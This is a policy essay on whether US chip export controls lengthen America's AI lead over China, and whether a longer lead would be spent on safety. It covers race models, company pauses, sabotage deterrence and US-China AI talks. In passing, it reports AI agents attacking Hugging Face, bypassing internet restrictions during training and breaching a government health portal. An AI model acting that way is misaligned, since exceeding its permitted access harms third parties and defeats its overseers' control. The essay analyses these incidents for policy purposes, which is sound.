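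Moonshot had this problem when it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model did very well on tests, but within days the company was apologising for how slowly it ran, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a release to avoid similar trouble. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to equal American ones but thought the United States would keep an important advantage because it has far more chips in total. Mallaby reasonably replies that a lead of three to six months in the best model matters little if China puts AI to use faster. But using AI across an economy or an army also takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips would slow that too.

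### What would settle the argument

The November rule offers an unusually good test of whether a lack of chips holds China back. If it does, and Commerce enforces the rule, laboratories that relied on rented Blackwells, such as Moonshot, should release later or weaker models in 2027. If money and experience explain the lag, it should stay at around seven months. But American companies are making distillation harder at the same time, so a wider lag could come from either change. Comparing Chinese laboratories with one another would help separate the two effects, because some depend much more than others on rented chips.

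If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei chips and the model comes close to the frontier, that would be strong evidence for the critics, especially if the company also has enough chips to offer it to many users. If V5 is late, or DeepSeek has to finish training it on Nvidia chips, Liang's warning of a shortage lasting at least three years will look more accurate.

The self-sufficiency argument also depends on how fast SMIC can raise the usable share of its chips above 26 per cent and how much high-bandwidth memory CXMT can produce. Analysts can estimate both without knowing how good Chinese models are. If both rise quickly, it will still be hard to tell how much of the progress came from the controls and how much from programmes Beijing had started years earlier.

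## Would a longer lead be spent on safety?

A longer lead over China reduces the danger of losing control of AI only if American companies use the extra time to go more slowly, and they could instead use it to get further ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. His answer is a longer lead, since a country far enough ahead can slow down and still be first.

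Whether the front-runner would choose to spend a longer lead on safety depends on its incentives. Researchers have studied these incentives with models of a race in which each competitor can give up safety for speed.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

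A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, since the AI turns out safe with probability s and is then worth e more to the team that built it. But the cut also makes a disaster slightly more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

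s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Teams are less careful when there are more of them or when they dislike one another more. They are more careful when µ is large, because the outcome then depends mainly on ability and skimping on safety gains little.

The lead enters the calculation when every team can see the others' capabilities. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the best team and the next. To win, the team behind would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader can raise its own safety until these two are equal, which happens at

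s = Δ ÷ e

If the enmity, e, is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader's AI a 20 per cent chance of being safe, and a lead of 0.4 gives it 40 per cent. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. So the leader would be more careful if chip controls widened its lead or if talks reduced the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when µ is 1.5. That value is arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

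| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to hurry.

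This seems to be an argument against telling Beijing how American AI is progressing, but these teams choose once and never react to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, presumably because neither firm can be sure the other has slowed down. The United States and China will watch each other for years, so the newer model is probably the better guide to whether they could slow down together.

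### How well the model fits two states

Some of the assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice* fit the United States and China well. There are few competitors, they distrust each other, a disaster would hurt both countries, and precautions often take time.

The model is less realistic about what a leader does with its advantage. In the model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it may as well spend its whole lead on safety. A real government might prefer a bigger military advantage, and a real company might prefer more customers. The model therefore partly assumes that a longer lead would be spent on safety, which supporters of withholding need to show.

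It also assumes that once one team has finished, the others can do no harm, whereas a Chinese laboratory two years behind could still release a dangerous model. Falling behind may even make developers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simplified AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also took account of how their opponent had behaved. Officials and engineers may act differently from players in a game, but if laboratories respond in the same way, tighter chip controls could make American companies more careful and Chinese ones more reckless.

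Governments may also be so hostile to their rivals that they would take full precautions only with a very long lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

The most important difference between the model and reality is that neither country is a single team. In the model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which in practice is usually another American company. Amodei said in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

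Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of DeepSeek. If chip controls put DeepSeek 24 months behind, OpenAI would still be only two months behind, and Anthropic would be under the same pressure to hurry. The American companies could use their extra lead over China to be more cautious only if they slowed down together, by agreement or because the law required it. One careful company would not be enough, since the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

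### How much delay a lead buys

If the American companies did slow down together, simple arithmetic shows how long they could keep it up. Suppose they move at a fraction r of China's pace. China then gains 1 − r months of ground every month, so a lead of L months lasts

L ÷ (1 − r) months

| American pace compared with China's | An 8-month lead lasts | A 24-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 8 months | 24 months |
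| Half | 16 months | 48 months |
| Three quarters | 32 months | 96 months |

A milder slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay is always L months. For example, after 16 months at half pace, American AI is eight months behind where it would otherwise have been.

Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. Today's lead of roughly eight months is shorter than that, and using all of it would let China catch up, which he wants to avoid. A 12-month lead, the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for, would allow a one-year delay but leave the United States with no lead afterward. A 24-month lead could allow the same delay and leave the United States a year ahead. The delay Amodei wants is therefore not possible for now without some restraint from China.

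Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes Amodei as expecting his proposed measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. But he also fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, American companies will face the first serious danger with about the lead they have now.

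In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks even two years is far too little. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Since no plausible lead is that long, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If Beijing insisted on racing, he thinks American companies should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

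Many safety measures take much less time than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that meant 2 per cent slower progress, an eight-month lead would last 400 months. The United States already has a long enough lead for tests, audits and published safety plans. It would need a much longer one only if it slowed the growth of capabilities for a year or more.

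### If China slows down too

The calculation so far assumes that China keeps its pace whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk disputes this, arguing that Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by following American ones. They distil American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data a few months after those companies did, when it is cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be about twice as far behind.

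If a share k of any American slowdown passes through to China, the same lead buys a longer delay:

delay = L ÷ (1 − k)

Suppose the lead is eight months and k is a half, so that China slows by half as much as the United States does. If the United States drops to half pace, China drops to three quarters. The lead then lasts 32 months, instead of the 16 it would last if China kept going at full pace. Over those 32 months, American development is delayed by 16 months, which would cover the first of Amodei's two years and part of the second.

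Nobody knows the value of k. It might be low at first, since Chinese laboratories would still have several months of American work to learn from, and rise as that ran out. It also depends on how well American companies protect their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but China will also depend less on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States will slow China less.

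Chinese developers show little sign of wanting to slow down. They released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for restraint, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's idea because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. But frequent releases don't prove fast progress, and DeepSeek could still slow down, despite the engineer's objection, if it could no longer learn from American models.

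ChinaTalk also considers having American companies keep developing AI but test each model for longer before release. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might not shrink. The delay would help against criminals who misuse released models, but it would do less about loss of control, since capabilities inside the companies would keep growing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so delaying the model's release would not have prevented the attack.

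Measuring the lead in months may also understate how much the United States could slow down without losing it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Like Anthropic, Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research, which would help the United States make up lost ground. On this view, chip controls make a slowdown feasible even if they add little to the lead in months. Parrack also considers risks, including that the controls fail or that China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. The second risk is another reason to treat the United States as several competitors.

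### The pauses of 2026

American companies were well ahead of China throughout 2026, so their conduct is some evidence of how companies with a lead behave. They slowed parts of their work, mostly after something had gone wrong.

In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training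 company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI was reacting to its own models each time, not to its lead over China. A comfortable lead may have made stopping easier, but a company whose software had broken into another company's systems would probably have had to act anyway.

Anthropic has tied its caution to a lead more directly. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the race model predicts, since a company in a tight race gave up a precaution that it might have kept with a longer lead. But the competitor need not be Chinese, so Anthropic could be two years ahead of DeepSeek and still have a reason not to pause if OpenAI were within a few months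 of it.

Anthropic had loosened a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before releasing a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released such a model without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment. If a company can rewrite its own policy under pressure, outsiders have little assurance about how it would use a longer lead.

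The best example of a leader choosing to slow down is Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are so closely matched.

Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects more from the company's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. He estimates that if companies did this throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two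 months.

Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise hardly suggests that investors expected the company to lose its position because of the delay. In September, Karpf had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A leader can gain if everybody slows down, because its rivals then find it harder to overtake. That interest might make the leader's caution more dependable, but it also gives rivals a reason to distrust that caution. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind have so far expressed support for Amodei's proposal.

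A change in Anthropic's overall speed is better evidence of how it would use a lead than any single pause. According to WPXI, the research nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic therefore sped up over the year, although it has argued more prominently than any other company for using a lead to be careful. Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to move others towards safer practices, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

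Trump, by contrast, cited the lead over China when he refused to slow AI development (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). According to 80,000 Hours, his former AI adviser David Sacks had argued that every month counted because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". A longer lead would weaken Sacks's argument, but it would not necessarily persuade Trump to slow down, because he treats the lead as something to protect and could still do so if it were 24 months.

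The lead over China thus played a clearer part in the government's refusal to slow down than in the companies' decisions to pause. This matters because the government is best placed to make American companies slow down together. Amodei says some useful ways for companies to coordinate are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Unless Washington provides that support or passes a law that binds all the companies, competition among them will probably use up much of any lead the chip controls create.

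### When a lead invites an attack

A longer lead could also provoke the kind of pre-emptive attack that Brakel warned about. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

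The threat of sabotage discourages a race for dominance, because Washington has less reason to start a project it expects Beijing to wreck. Beijing could use covert cyberattacks, for instance to corrupt a training run, or in the extreme case fire missiles at data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They still want states to compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

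If this is right, a lead can become too large to be safe. China can hope to close a gap of eight months, but as the gap approaches two years, that hope fades and sabotage becomes more attractive. American companies would then face the greatest risk of attack just as they gained enough time to slow down. Slowing down might calm Beijing, but only if Beijing could see it, since from outside a company that has paused training looks much like one training in secret.

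MAIM depends on noticing a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it, which is much harder than noticing a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, and companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. China might therefore attack too late, or because of a false rumour.

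Beijing may also lack a threat that is both believable and strong enough. A cyberattack could ruin months of training, but a company with saved copies could repair its systems and start again. To cause years of delay, China would probably have to destroy data centres on American soil, and Washington might doubt that Beijing would risk war with a nuclear power. The threat could also lead American companies to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make it harder for either country to see what the other was building.

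China's willingness to attack depends on how much it thinks it would lose if it lost the AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If China's leaders trusted their nuclear weapons to protect them, they would have less reason to risk an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think racing would make nuclear conflict more likely, and they prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

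That kind of deterrence could give Washington a reason to slow down even without a large lead. Each country would accept limits because the other could damage its AI projects. For that purpose, a longer lead might do more harm than good, since the country falling behind has the most reason to carry out its threat.

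## Do the controls prevent agreement or bring it about?

Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate any limits on AI that both accept, even if threats of sabotage helped enforce them. Their officials have talked about AI on and off since 2023, with the chip controls in force throughout. The talks have produced little, and some critics blame the controls. McGuire thinks tighter controls would eventually make the talks more productive.

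### Talks under Biden

In November 2023, only a month after Washington tightened the chip controls, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister still seemed serious about wanting a direct line for AI emergencies.

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The two governments' public accounts also differed. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* reports that the White House's National Security Council called the talks "candid and constructive" and said its envoys had raised the misuse of AI by China and others. Beijing said its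 representatives had rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure".

Knight and Singer blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He also thinks they found loss of control abstract because China was focused on using AI across its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks.

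If the danger really seemed abstract to the Chinese delegation, lifting the controls would have removed a complaint without making anyone more worried about runaway AI. But if Remler is right, its lack of interest may have been partly a bargaining position.

Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan describes it more narrowly, saying that humans should control decisions to use the weapons. Under his version, an army could still use AI to search radar data for signs of a missile attack, as long as a person decided how to respond. About two weeks after the meeting, the United States added its controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

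Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

### The revival of 2026

That changed after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel, and they told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. A senior American official said the White House wanted something like the channels the two countries have in other sensitive areas, though its form was "yet to be determined". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the summit to start a new round of AI safety talks. By then Washington had been willing for four months to license sales of the H200.

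InfoCom reports that Bessent made the channel his priority in the meetings to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington in September. American officials announced plans for it before the leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump was resisting new curbs on AI at the time.

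Each government then published its own list of results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A day later, China's State Council announced the same two things in almost the same words, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). However, the Chinese text gave the date of the exchange as "in" November and still used the term AI, although the White House had claimed that the leaders agreed to call it super intelligence.

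On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing models and on keeping human judgement in command, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later his department, the Treasury, contributed to the rule against renting chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to the Chinese account, Xi appealed to keep AI under human control, and both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. Washington had not published its own account by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, but he told the other leaders at the gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist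 regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange was a separate event. The Korea Times had taken it to mean the leaders' own meeting, and accounts of Shenzhen describe no other session on AI. Expectations were low in any case. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that the realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks.

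The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). The leaders will have to divide their time there between AI and the tariff truce, which they left unsettled in Shenzhen.

### What the two governments have agreed

The table separates what the governments agreed from how they recorded it. None of the results is a treaty.

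| Meeting | Result on AI | How the governments recorded it | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks | Both announced it | Tightened a month earlier |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | Conflicting accounts | Unchanged since October 2023 |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons | Both affirmed it | Tightened two weeks later |
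| Beijing, May 2026 | New round of talks | Announced at the summit | H200 sales possible under licence |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Separate texts with small differences | H200 sales possible, rentals still open |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to take part in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Rental rule took effect the same day |

The Shenzhen understanding is the least well documented. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described it in more than one way on CNBC, judging by the quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major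 military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the other two.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would technically be involved in the decision but would have little time to question the recommendation.

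The leaders were able to agree on a written text in Shenzhen when they wanted one. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war "must never be fought", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of officials in international courts. The declaration was easy to sign because it committed the three countries to very little, and Putin said nobody would have to comply. Even so, the AI understanding was not put into an agreed written text.

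Other parts of the relationship have more working channels for talks. Officials held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

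### What the incident channel still needs

A government can share only the information it has. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. RAND found that China already had some rules of this kind.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Before then, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents they were, however good communication between the two governments was.

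The two governments also have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Triolo suggests that an alert might be due when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, since the company is American. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack might not be serious enough to meet that standard. An OpenAI agent later breached a health data portal run by the Australian government. Triolo's suggestion would not cover that breach, because it happened in neither country, but Beijing would surely want to know that an American agent had got into a foreign government's system.

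A low threshold would produce many alerts, mostly about minor events, and each would reveal something about what a model can do. With a high threshold, the first alert might come after the hospital had lost its computers.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A company or government has some reason to report an accident, because it wants the other side to know that nobody ordered it, but it would not report its own attack. After an attack, the channel would mainly let one government ask the other whether it was responsible, and the government asking would have to decide whether to believe the answer. Sisson adds that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word should reach both leaders quickly, so the people operating the channel would need a way to contact them at any hour.

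Triolo thinks each country would probably need technical staff dedicated to the channel, perhaps at its existing AI safety institution. In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISI, which already tests Chinese models. Its staff would need to judge within hours whether an incident met the threshold and what they could safely disclose.

That last judgement may be the hardest, because a warning detailed enough to be useful can also help an attacker. Suppose an American model found a flaw in software that power companies use worldwide. Beijing could use a detailed alert to repair the Chinese grid, or to attack another country's grid before its operators installed the repair. A vague alert would be safer to send but would help Chinese engineers less. Triolo believes the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but will last only if the two sides protect the sensitive information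 they share.

Washington could do all of this without lifting a single chip control.

### Whether the controls have blocked agreement

The Geneva meeting is the best evidence that the controls hinder agreement, since Chinese officials used it to complain about them. But the Peru understanding came six months later under the same controls, so the controls alone cannot explain why Geneva failed. The Peru understanding concerned nuclear weapons, which may have been an easier subject because both governments could already picture a nuclear disaster.

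The long break in the talks also fits this explanation badly. According to Sullivan, it was the Trump team that lost interest in early 2025. Washington then loosened the controls by allowing H20 sales again, but the AI talks did not resume until May 2026, four months after Washington began considering H200 licences. It is doubtful that the H200 decision brought them back, because Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the chips, and Greer said the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the summit.

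Xi spoke about AI with Trump shortly before the rental rule of November 2026 and again three days after its release. Both times he asked for cooperation and wanted AI to stay under human control, so a major new restriction made no visible difference to what he requested. That is only his public position, and Chinese officials could still retaliate by being slow or unhelpful when the two sides set up the channel.

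Distrust over the controls may do more damage in harder negotiations. A government that suspects a trap can still accept a phone line, because it gives up almost nothing and can stop answering. It has much more reason to refuse a cap on training, which could leave it permanently behind. The two countries have not seriously negotiated anything like such a cap, so we can learn little from their talks so far about how much the controls would hurt those negotiations.

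### Whether pressure or alarm brought the two sides together

On McGuire's theory, China should become more interested in limits as it falls further behind. Remler offers some support for this. He says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". He also says that leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained about their shortage of compute, and that some of them doubt they will ever catch up. If the chip controls caused part of that shortage, they may also have contributed to Beijing's interest in talking.

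But much of the push for the channel in 2026 came from the American side. The White House wanted it before the Beijing summit, and Bessent worked on it before the Washington summit. If pressure on China were the main cause, Beijing should have been more eager than Washington. Xi did ask for safeguards in September while Trump resisted them, which fits McGuire's theory better, although the country that is behind gives up little by calling for safeguards.

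McGuire does not claim that the current pressure is enough. He said on a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is still near enough to believe it can catch up. He does think dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His theory explains small results now and predicts larger ones once the gap is wide, but nobody can test that prediction yet.

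Pressure on Beijing does seem to have worked in an older case. In September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets or knowingly support such hacking. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement, and the Los Angeles Times includes the cyber negotiations among the deals that Washington thinks in hindsight put American companies at a disadvantage.

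The 2015 sanctions also differed from the chip controls in that Beijing could hope to avoid them by agreeing to what Washington wanted. McGuire does not intend to trade the chip controls, so Beijing cannot end them by signing a safety agreement. Under his plan, Beijing's incentive to agree has to come from fear of American AI itself. The 2015 case is therefore a better precedent for Mallaby's trade than for McGuire's pressure.

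Alarm about AI fits the timing best. The White House had shown little interest in the dialogue for more than a year, and Sullivan said its attitude changed within a few weeks of Mythos. The two countries announced the channel two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the channel is meant for emergencies such as an out-of-control agent. China's minister of state security also named Mythos as a new danger to the country's networks.

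Alarm explains the Peru understanding less well, because no comparable shock preceded it. Alarm also hasn't produced any limits on AI. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Even after the summer's incidents, Trump was still promising in Shenzhen that nobody would stifle the technology.

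Beijing's alarm is also hard to separate from American pressure. A Chinese official who reads about Mythos can worry about criminals and accidents, as an American official can, but also about only the rival having such a model. If a Chinese laboratory had built an equally good one in the same month, Beijing might still have wanted an incident channel, or it might have felt less need for one. That did not happen, perhaps partly because of the chip controls, so nobody can observe what Beijing would have done.

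### Other reasons for the two governments to talk

Trump and Xi also had reasons to talk besides AI. They wanted to preserve the trade truce, and Washington wanted Chinese minerals. The September announcement on AI came in a package with lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Two governments that need achievements for a summit may well include an incident channel because it is easy to agree on.

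The leaders also worked hard on their personal relationship. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reports. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, has assured Beijing that Washington does not seek the "strangulation of China". With relations this friendly, talks on AI might have gone ahead even without Mythos.

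The controls may be one reason for Xi's friendliness. Garcia Herrero thinks Xi needs Trump in order to stop further restrictions. If she is right, the controls do encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI, but because it hopes for relief from them, whereas McGuire expects it to cooperate because it fears American models. A China that wants relief would lose interest in cooperating once it concluded that relief was not coming.

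Some former American officials argue that talks about safety are useful because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, Chow reports. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American AI in the same way, so attending the talks does not prove that either side is worried about a catastrophe.

Six meetings are too few to separate all these causes, and the chip controls were in force at all six. One agreement is enough to disprove the claim that controls make any agreement impossible. But the meetings cannot disprove the claim that controls are necessary for agreement, because none took place without them.

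Members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to increase oversight of chip licences for China and close gaps in the rules on cloud computing, according to UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*. If the measures pass and Beijing still helps to set up the incident channel, that would be more evidence that modest cooperation can survive tighter controls. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the trade truce might collapse at about the same time.

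### Export controls and arms control in the Cold War

The Cold War superpowers also negotiated all their main arms control agreements while export controls were in force. From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted until 1994. Its lists covered weapons and nuclear equipment as well as civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools.

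In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. That August they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a 1971 agreement that more closely resembles the plan for AI incidents, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon. The first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972.

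Washington relaxed the export controls during the détente of the early 1970s, when the superpowers agreed to limit missiles, and tightened them after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. In 1987 Washington was in an uproar because a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had broken the CoCom rules by selling the Soviets machines for making quieter submarine propellers. The strict controls did not prevent Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that December to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles.

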